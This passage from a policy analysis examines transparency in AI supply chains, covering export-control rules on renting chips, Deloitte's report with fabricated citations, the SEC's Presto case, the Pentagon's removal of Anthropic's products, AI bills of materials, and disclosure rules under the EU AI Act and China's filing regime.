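Checks on chip tenants raise far fewer privacy concerns, because a customer renting 759 H100s is almost always a company. But an operator that monitors machines to confirm that they run only a recommender system may see the tenant's trade secrets, so the tenant might reasonably prefer an outside auditor.

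Chip suppliers have already excluded more customers than the November rule requires. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, firms that rent out AI computing, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that Nvidia itself had let customers rent up to half their chips to Chinese companies. For a neocloud with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's limit would allow 5,000 for Chinese tenants, the rule allows 758 without a licence, and the sellers' condition allows none. Under that condition, a Chinese online shop also could not use the exemption for recommender systems, because nobody would rent to it.

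Sellers are understandably cautious, because a company that sells to a neocloud with one small Chinese tenant relies on the neocloud to notice when that tenant grows, and the profit on a single sale may not justify the legal risk. BIS could reduce this over-caution by publishing a list of checks that would protect sellers who carry them out from liability for what they could not discover. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and how it adds up sites.

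Individuals also lose access through no fault of their own, and the Beijing co-founder who lost Claude Code may be one of them. People without a current identity document, such as some refugees, cannot pass the checks, and neither can people whose documents come from a country that the developer does not serve. Supporters of checks can reply that a developer can keep its ordinary models open and ask for documents only for the capabilities that would do the most damage if misused. This is the strongest reply, but it fails if developers extend the checks to everything for convenience.

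Cost is a weaker objection to identity checks on customers of computing power than on customers of models. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so spending a few thousand dollars to investigate the tenant's owners would add little. For a gateway whose customers spend $10 a month, even a cheap identity check could consume much of the first month's revenue from each customer.

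The larger costs of the November rule come from lost business. Within a week, thousands of Nvidia B300 chips were on sale, many meant for data centres that served Chinese firms, and B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Owners of half-finished data centres in Malaysia bear much of this loss, while other companies pay less to rent chips.

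### Where refused customers go

Some buyers who fail a check will look for a supplier that does not check. A customer refused by OpenAI or Anthropic can go to a relay, and a Chinese company that cannot rent chips lawfully can try to smuggle them. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips.

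Nanos and colleagues support the estimate partly with trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it first shipped them. The gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not how many hold restricted chips, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers, as the analysts acknowledge. They infer that servers sent through Indonesia and Malaysia held AI chips because those servers averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each. That inference is reasonable, though the 1.5-gigawatt total also rests on private data that outsiders cannot check.

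If smuggling is this large, a ban on renting may push some computing to places American officials cannot see. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a tenant and hand over its records, but American officials have no such control over a server in Shenzhen. Egan and Heim made this argument for regulating rented computing instead of forbidding it, and it favours granting licences, with reporting conditions, to Chinese customers whose work is plainly civilian. The opposing argument is that American officials cannot reliably tell which work is civilian, and that rented chips are easier to get, and probably easier to run well, than smuggled ones. If so, a ban on renting slows Chinese developers even if some of them find another way. Both arguments are plausible, and the rule has been in effect for only two weeks, which is too short a time to show which is right.

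Open-weight models limit what any check on model customers can achieve. Someone OpenAI turns away can download Kimi K2.5, whose 1.04 trillion parameters take up about 520 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A single rented server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is enough to hold the model, and the server is at about 1% of the threshold in the November rule. No developer would check that person's identity, and the company renting out the server would have no reason to ask about a parent company in Hangzhou.

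## Undisclosed AI in contracted services, from Deloitte to the Pentagon's suppliers

A customer that buys a finished service often cannot see which AI models its supplier used, because it receives only a report or a working system. An Australian government department, the US securities regulator and the Pentagon each faced this problem in 2025 and 2026, and they relied on documents and formal statements rather than tests of a model's answers.

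### Deloitte's report for the Australian employment department

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$439,000 and came under a standing agreement, or panel, through which agencies buy consulting. Deloitte delivered the 237-page final report on July 4, 2025.

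Three days earlier, an official had sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems that included broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Eight links had a stray space in the address, and three led to missing pages. The official treated them as layout errors, and most of them probably were.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed some of the sources did not exist. He told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted media outlets to a report "full of fabricated references". On August 22, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department examples. Deloitte had attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had written neither. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a "Justice Davis"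 in a court case over welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, and the order contains neither the quoted words nor the paragraphs Deloitte cited for them.

False references suggest that someone used a language model, but a careless person can also garble a citation. In a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law, Deloitte confirmed that it had used AI for two purposes. With the employment department's consent, it had analysed the system's code using ChatGPT-based tools running in the department's own cloud account. Then, just before delivery, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They checked the results but missed some of the errors.

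The corrected report appeared in early October with a new disclosure, which RealKM (2025) reproduces from the Australian Financial Review. It names the approved tool for analysing code, a tool chain based on "Azure OpenAI GPT-4o" that the department licensed and hosted. In a letter of September 26, Deloitte wrote that it had updated the methodology to record the "agreed use" of AI. The letter's list of changes includes the corrected citations but mentions neither MyAssist nor the use of AI on the citations. MyAssist also used GPT-4o, so the same model may have written the false references. But a reader of the corrected report would learn only about the AI use that the client had approved, not the use that caused the errors.

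Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew what caused the errors, but Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw replied that nobody had told her department that AI was responsible. In her letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, she asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, because the payment depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had admitted breaking its internal policy on telling clients about AI. She cited no contract term that required disclosure, so the contract probably had none.

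Deloitte repaid the instalment, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the party's account of a Senate hearing. Deloitte's chief executive apologised on October 14. The firm maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and it kept more than three-quarters of the fee. Public servants checked the report's citations one by one. In December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

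### What Australia changed

The government already had contract terms that would have helped. Its Digital Transformation Agency had issued model AI clauses by July 2025, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) noted at the time that agencies did not have to use them. The clauses require suppliers to keep records of their AI use. They also let an agency ban particular systems, such as DeepSeek, which the government has told agencies to keep out of use. The law firm Mallesons explains that a ban covers every direct and indirect supplier.

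After the Deloitte affair, the Department of Finance rewrote the standard forms for two consulting panels. When an agency asks for quotes, it now chooses whether to allow AI. If it allows AI, bidders must state which systems they will use, how and to what extent, and how they will handle data. The winner may use only the approved systems and must check their output and keep detailed records. The Oberon Review reported that the government's AI plan also calls for clauses that make contractors fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI.

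Under these terms, staff who used MyAssist for the citations without approval would have broken the contract, giving the department a stronger claim than one based on Deloitte's internal policy. The department would still have depended on Deloitte to declare the tool, or on an outsider such as Rudge to notice the result. The records would then have shown which tool had produced which page.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador made a similar change and now requires bidders to say whether and how they intend to use AI. It did so after errors in another Deloitte report, a human resources study for which it had paid about C$1.6 million. The Canadian Press obtained the 2023 contract and found no provisions on AI. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of research citations.

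### Presto and the duty to investors

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a speech recognition system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. On January 14, 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against the company (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Part of the case, according to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the order, was that Presto described the product to investors as its own technology from November 2021 to September 2022, although another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit then in use.

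Presto then introduced its own version and claimed that it eliminated human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC found that Presto "relied heavily" on workers in foreign countries (quoted in Ropes & Gray, 2025).

Presto published a "non-intervention" rate that hid those workers' role. Gunderson Dettmer's *'AI-Washing'* explains that the rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restaurant staff step in on 5 of 100 orders and workers abroad on another 80. Presto's method would give a rate of 95%, although only 15 orders went through without human help.

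Testing the system at the drive-through would not have shown who owned the speech recognition, and customers whose orders were correct had little reason to ask. A restaurant chain had whatever rights its contract gave it. Investors had a stronger claim to that information because Presto was listed on the Nasdaq exchange until September 2024. The SEC relied on section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids obtaining money through misleading statements of material fact when selling securities, and on rules that require accurate company reports and internal controls over them (NYU Law lists the provisions). A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Whether Presto owned its technology and whether it needed human workers affected its costs, its dependence on a supplier and how easily a rival could copy it, so both facts clearly meet that test.

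Under section 17(a)(2), the SEC also needs to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive. This makes investor law useful against a listed company that passes off a rented model as its own. But investor law does not require the company to name its supplier to customers, and it would not have helped Cursor's users when Anysphere, a private company, left Kimi out of a launch post.

Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order and paid no civil penalty, as The D&O Diary notes. A week before the order, Presto (2025) had announced the sale of its assets to investors who would run the business as a private company. The new owners would not have to file the kind of public reports on which the SEC had based its case.

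### The ban on Claude in defence work

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove Anthropic's products from its entire supply chain in a dispute that began over the company's usage rules. According to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

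The next day, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the military to sabotage or spying. He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the relevant contract clauses cover only that work. A contractor could therefore still use Claude for its civilian clients.

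A Pentagon memo of March 6 gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline, according to Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The Pentagon allowed exemptions only for critical operations with no viable alternative. A nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The April memo also dropped the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report all uses of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1.

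Mayer Brown found in July that different agencies, and even offices within one agency, were sending contractors different certification forms with different deadlines. Prime contractors, which hold the main contract and hire others, were adding their own. On most forms, companies were asked to confirm that Anthropic's products were absent from their defence-related systems and contract work. Some forms went further than the contracts required, and some required companies that found Claude to submit a removal plan with a fixed end date. The firm advised reading each form closely before signing, which was sensible, because a company that gives the government a false certificate to get paid can be liable under the False Claims Act if it acts knowingly, in deliberate ignorance of the truth or with reckless disregard for it.

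### How a contractor could look for Claude

A contractor can check its own accounts fairly easily by searching for Anthropic invoices, staff subscriptions and network traffic to Anthropic's servers. These searches miss Claude bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because the invoice and often the network address belong to the cloud company. The contractor therefore also has to check which models each of its cloud accounts uses.

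Other companies' software is much harder to check. A subcontractor's tool normally calls the model from the subcontractor's own servers, so the prime contractor's network records show only the subcontractor's address. Breaking Defense notes that software companies' partnerships can hide the use of Anthropic's products from the end user. The tool may also go through a gateway, or switch from GPT to Claude when GPT is unavailable. A contractor therefore has to ask each supplier about backup models as well as the usual one.

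Fingerprinting could support a suspicion that a tool uses Claude, but it is a poor way to prove that Claude is absent. If a tool sends one request in 50 to Claude, an eight-question LLMmap test has only a 15% chance of reaching it. Written answers from suppliers are also weaker evidence than they look. If a contractor has 200 software suppliers and each has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "no Claude", the chance that all 200 answers are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so a careful company could sign a false certificate in good faith.

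The Air Force laboratory's memo made this worse by covering all "products or services provided by Anthropic" and its affiliates. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer whom Alper quotes, expected contractors to struggle to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to other software. Code that a subcontractor's programmer wrote with Claude Code is also hard to rule out, because the finished program may contain no trace of the tool.

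The risk also depends on how a contractor gets the model and what it uses it for. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it failed in military use. Anthropic could do that more easily on its own servers than on Amazon's Bedrock, where AWS runs a copy in accounts that Anthropic cannot access. Even on Bedrock, a new version could contain unwanted changes. A contractor's scheduling tool poses less danger than software that helps choose targets. A ban that made these distinctions would have been easier to obey and would have focused effort where a hidden model could do harm.

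### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI, and that Anthropic had not received the hearing it was due. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The Pentagon's decision to continue contract talks with Anthropic immediately after calling it a danger was strong evidence for that finding.

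On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

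Both decisions can stand because they concern different laws, but a contractor cannot rely on the California one to keep using Claude on a covered contract. The September 29 deadline came four days after the Washington ruling. Earlier that month, officials expected to finish moving classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). There appears to be no public count of the contractors' certificates, so outsiders cannot tell how much hidden use of Claude the search found or missed.

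On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. If Anthropic wins, contractors will have paid to remove software they were entitled to use, and some will want to reinstall it.

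### A clause that would ask for a list

On March 6, the day of the Pentagon's first memo, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole US government, published a draft clause on AI. Fox Rothschild (2026) explains that it could apply to new and existing contracts on the GSA's main purchasing schedule. Within 30 days of winning a contract, contractors would have to disclose every AI system they use to perform it, according to Hayes, Shirley and Timm. They would also have to state whether anyone had configured a system to comply with foreign or US state rules, and could use only "American AI systems".

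The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using certain AI. The GSA would ask them for a list of the AI they use, and a company that already kept one could have searched it to answer the Pentagon. The table compares the terms.

| Terms | When the supplier answers | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Australian panel forms | With its quote | Name the AI systems and their uses, then keep to those approved and keep records |
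| Australian model clauses (optional) | During the contract | Keep records, and keep banned systems out of its whole supply chain |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's bidding forms | With its proposal | Say whether and how it will use AI |
| GSA's draft clause | Within 30 days after winning | Disclose all AI systems and use only American ones |
| Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | By deadlines that differed between offices | Certify that no covered Anthropic product remains |

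The Australian forms have the better timing, because the agency gets the information before it chooses a supplier and can refuse.

Contractors have several grounds for objecting to the GSA's draft. A small firm may be unable to make a large software supplier name its models. A list made at the start of a contract goes out of date when a supplier switches models, and one that covers every tool, including meeting transcription software, would make the important entries hard to find. The word "American" is also unclear for derived models. Composer 2, for example, came from a San Francisco company that built it by further training a Beijing company's model.

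The most serious problem is a term, described by Hayes and colleagues, that would prevent a company's own rules from overriding lawful federal uses. A contractor that resells access to Claude cannot grant the government rights that Anthropic withholds from the contractor, so it would have to break one of the two contracts or stop offering Claude. This part of the draft would turn a disclosure rule into a way of excluding developers whose usage policies the government dislikes.

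The other objections are reasons to narrow the duty. The GSA could limit the list to systems that handle government data or shape what the government receives, and require suppliers to update it whenever the model changes. A supplier that will not name its model publicly could name it to the contracting officer in confidence.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components inside a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and the data used to train them. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, security teams can search these lists for that component instead of examining every program they own.

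The US government's basic guidance, issued by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2021, set seven minimum fields for listing the components of ordinary software: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifier, its relationship to other components, who wrote the list and when. The list must also mark where a component's further dependencies are unknown to its author. A 2025 draft update from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a hash of the component's file, its licence, the tool that produced the list and the stage of development at which the tool ran.

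These fields do not cover training data or a model's limits, but two widely used file formats can record both. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has sections for models and datasets, with fields for the type of model, its training and its known limitations. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, can also record the model from which another was derived and the outside services that a product calls. The last feature matters most for wrappers. A rented model is not inside the product, so even a complete list of installed files could omit it.

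A useful list for the clinic's assistant in the first section would start with the app company's software, followed by the gateway, the cloud host and Claude with its version number. If the gateway could also send requests to a second model, the list would need to include that model too.

| Case | What a full list would have settled | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | That MyAssist ran on two OpenAI models | That staff used it, and ChatGPT, on the citations |
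| Presto | That another company owned the speech recognition | The workers abroad who completed orders |
| Pentagon's ban | Which products called Claude, if every supplier kept its list current | Code that programmers wrote with Claude |
| Cursor | That Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 | Whether Moonshot had authorised the use |

The parts list would have helped the Pentagon's contractors most, because they needed to find a component. Deloitte's client needed a record of work, such as the new Australian forms require, because a parts list for MyAssist would have been the same whether or not staff had used the tool. In Presto's case, the list would have helped only if it had reached investors or an auditor, and Presto could have omitted the supplier from it, as it did in its filings.

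A bill of materials is a supplier's own statement, and its hashes identify a file but don't prove that it produced a particular answer. A cryptographic proof such as FlashProve's could check the entry for a model, if the host agreed to generate the proof. Even without a proof, the list puts the supplier's claims in writing. Deloitte's client had to argue from professional standards because nobody had required the firm to state which tools it would use and for what. The SEC could act against Presto because the company had put its false claims in writing.

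Government buyers can demand such a list because they can give the contract to someone else. A clinic buying a standard subscription usually has to accept the seller's terms, so it will probably see a list only if a larger customer has insisted on one or a law requires it.

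## What the EU AI Act and China's filing rules make companies disclose

A clinic that cannot bargain with its software supplier depends on the law to learn which model it is using. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, companies mostly share information with one another privately, while China requires public apps to display the name of the model they use.

### What a model's developer owes the companies that build on it

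The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A product and the model inside it can have different providers. In the clinic example, Anthropic is the provider of Claude, the app company is the provider of the assistant, and the clinic is the deployer.

Claude, GPT and Kimi are general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the main clause on such models, lists four duties. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

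The documentation for other companies must cover at least the items listed in *Annex XII* of the Act. These include the model's intended tasks, the developer's acceptable use policy, the release date and how the model works with other software. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions the model's architecture, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The model's name is not a separate item, presumably because a company that orders a model knows which one it ordered. Developers must offer the documentation without waiting for a request, but they may protect trade secrets.

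This duty extends only one step down the chain. Anthropic must inform the app company, but the clinic builds nothing, so it has no right to the documentation. In a similar example from the European Commission, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act. Documentation also doesn't help a buyer whose supplier substitutes models. A company that pays a relay for GPT-5 but gets answers from a small open-weight model could hold accurate documentation for the wrong model.

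Getting the documentation can be difficult even without a relay. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own brand and struggled to ensure that OpenAI delivered the documentation it needed. The company's own compliance did not depend on these documents because it had excluded high-risk uses. OpenAI may not have been required to provide them yet, since models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

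Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from the documentation duties if their licence is free and open-source, they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and the model poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence can require attribution and still qualify for the exemption, but not if it restricts use above a certain number of users. Moonshot's display clause for large products built on Kimi K2.5 has elements of both, but is probably closer to an attribution requirement.

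A developer may also prohibit the use of its model in the EU. If another company still sells a product built on the model there, that company becomes the model's provider and must produce documentation that it may be unable to write. An app company whose gateway switched to such a model without notice could have this problem without knowing it.

### High-risk systems and their suppliers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, education, policing or the safety of certain products. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways a company that only sells or uses a system can take over the provider's duties.

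- The company puts its own name on a high-risk system. A clinic that rebranded an emergency triage tool would become its provider, unless the contract left the duties with the app company.
- The company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- The company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic could do this by using its appointment assistant to rank applicants for a nursing job.

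In the third case, the app company would stop being the provider of that particular system but would have to help the clinic comply. Under amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the app company does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which could take just one sentence in its terms of service.

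The clause on suppliers is more useful for uncovering a hidden model. The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of parts. The provider must also describe in its technical file any pre-trained system it used, so a triage company could hardly accept a gateway that refused to name its model.

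Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads Kimi for a triage tool therefore appears to need an agreement with Moonshot, a firm it may never have contacted. The published licence might count as the agreement, but it provides little of the information the clause is meant to secure.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain and on substantial modification.

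None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems in service before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a private clinic that buys a triage tool in 2026 and leaves it unchanged may never benefit from these duties.

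### What the patient learns

Ordinary users have rights under Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers must design a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the wording). Mayer Brown explains that, under the new guidelines, AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act. The patient with the swollen knee would therefore learn that she is writing to an AI system that acts for the clinic, but Article 50 does not entitle her to know that the model is Claude.

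Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also add machine-readable marks so that others can detect that the output is artificial. The marks need not identify the model. A mark might reveal the developer by accident if only that developer's detector recognises it, but a patient could not rely on this.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

The Act's public training summary can reveal a model's origin in one situation, when a company has trained another developer's model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself. The Act does not specify how much modification this takes. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and uses computing as an indicator. By that indicator, a company becomes a provider when its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original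 model.

Composer 2 is far above this threshold. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing, so M / B is about 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. The table compares other cases, the first of which is hypothetical.

| Model | Original developer's share of total computing | M / B | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot fine-tuned on a firm's documents | 99% | 0.01 | No |
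| Exactly at the threshold | 75% | 0.33 | Not quite |
| Composer 2 | 25% | 3 | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 5.7 | Yes |

Robinson's figure is only an estimate, but a large error would not change the result. The ratio would fall to a third only if Moonshot had used nine times as much computing as Cursor assumed. The ratio could also be lower under the Commission's rules for models without systemic risk, which count only computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. That may exclude much of the computing used to generate practice attempts in reinforcement learning, but eight-ninths of Cursor's computing would have to be excluded for the ratio to reach a third.

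A new provider's duties cover only the modification. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it has to document its changes, publish a training summary for the data it added, have a copyright policy for that data and appoint a representative in the EU. As long as it offers the model only inside its own editor, no other company is entitled to the documentation. But the summary is public, and the AI Office's template for it includes a field for the models a new model derives from. A complete summary would therefore name Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's users could have learned this from it instead of from a developer who used a proxy.

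Composer 2 may cross the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations of training computing, even if Kimi K2.5 does not. When a model starts from existing weights, the computing behind those weights counts towards the total. On Robinson's figure, Composer 2's total is four times that of its base, so it would reach the threshold if the base took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission estimates training computing as 6 × parameters × tokens. With Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active parameters, 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations correspond to about 13 trillion tokens. This is a rough estimate because the formula is meant for models that use all their parameters at once. Still, the Commission's own examples include much smaller models trained on 18 and 36 trillion tokens, so Composer 2 could well be over the threshold. If it is, Cursor would have to notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and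 report serious incidents.

In July 2025, the European Commission expected few modifications to meet its criterion for treating the modifier as a provider. Composer 2 appeared eight months later, and the Commission still tells developers that a modifier becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances".

Users get much less information when a modification falls below the threshold. A company such as Harvey, which fine-tuned a legal model from Kimi K3, does not have to publish a summary if it used less than a third of the computing Moonshot used. There may also be no one required to update the base model's documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act and the guidelines do not specify who is responsible for smaller modifications, though they seem to imply that it is the original developer, even if that developer changed nothing. Moonshot would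 struggle to describe training that Harvey did on Harvey's own data.

Endal and colleagues also object that a modifier may find the threshold hard to measure and that changes requiring little computing can alter a model's risks. For example, a company could weaken a model's safety training this way. The Commission can reply that the computing figure is only an indicator, so such a change could still count if it affects the model's risks significantly. For modifiers that can neither learn nor estimate the original computing, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, either a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk or a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that doesn't know how the base model is classified cannot tell which of these applies, and they differ by a factor of 100.

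Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Filing, registration and labels in China

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must first complete a filing (备案) with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that investigated Moonshot and DeepSeek in September. According to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026), the company submits a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages that covers the origin of its training data, its tests of the model's content for 31 risks in five categories, and its plans for emergencies. A company that skips the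 filing may face fines, suspension or removal of its app from app stores.

Wrappers have an easier route. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of November 20, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an app that directly calls a filed model through an API or by other means registers (登记) with the regulator's local office. The procedures apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot would be covered, but an assistant that only reschedules appointments might not be.

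After launch, the app's operator must show which filed or registered service it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page, and include the model's name and its filing or registration number. If a Shanghai company sold a chatbot that called Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, customers could see the name Qwen there.

The Chinese label helps when a company rents a model and leaves it unchanged, but it is less informative about derived models. The lighter registration covers apps that call a filed model directly. A company that trains its own model from an open-weight base would apparently file and display that model under its own name. If Cursor had launched Composer 2 in China this way, the label could have read "Composer 2" and left out Kimi. The EU's training summary would help in that case.

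### Evidence on compliance

The regulator publishes totals every two months, and they have grown quickly. The table combines its November notice with earlier totals from Sun, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
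| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local offices registered 68 apps in May and June and 224 in September and October. Companies may be taking the rule more seriously, or there may be more apps. The notices give neither the number of apps that should have registered nor the number that display a correct label, so the totals show that many companies use the system but not what share comply.

Other evidence suggests that a substantial part of the market ignores the rules. The relays that resell Claude and GPT presumably have no filed model to name. Sun writes that only firms that have passed through the filing system exist, which may fairly describe large Chinese companies but leaves out the relays.

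A displayed label can also be false. If Anthropic's account is right, some people who chose Kimi got answers from Claude, and a correct filing number for Kimi would not have alerted them. Companies file before launch, and the regulator's notices do not mention later tests to check which model is answering. The regulator's investigation of Moonshot and DeepSeek concerned data transfers, so it does not show that officials check labels.

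### Private documentation or a public label

The table shows what each party in a chain like the clinic's could learn, assuming that the Chinese rules cover the app.

| Party | Under the EU AI Act | Under China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Documentation from the model's developer, with exemptions | Needs the filed model's details to register |
| Clinic | Nothing about the model by right; instructions for use if the system is high-risk | The model's name and number, from the label |
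| Patient | That she is dealing with AI, and for whom an agent acts | The model's name and number, from the label |
| Regulator | Documentation on request | Filing or registration before launch |

The EU's approach gives detailed information to the companies that can use it. Learning about a model's known failures helps an app company design a safer assistant but would do little for a patient. Because the documentation stays confidential, developers can share more than they would publish, and app companies do not have to reveal their suppliers to competitors. The EU also does not require companies to get approval for what their chatbots may write.

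However, outsiders cannot check documents they never see. Under Article 53, the clinic would still not know which developer's healthcare rules apply to it, and a researcher who suspects substitution in an EU product may have no advertised model to test against. A Chinese label names a model, so an auditor could compare an app that displays "Qwen" with the official model. A mismatch would be a reason to investigate the app's public claim.

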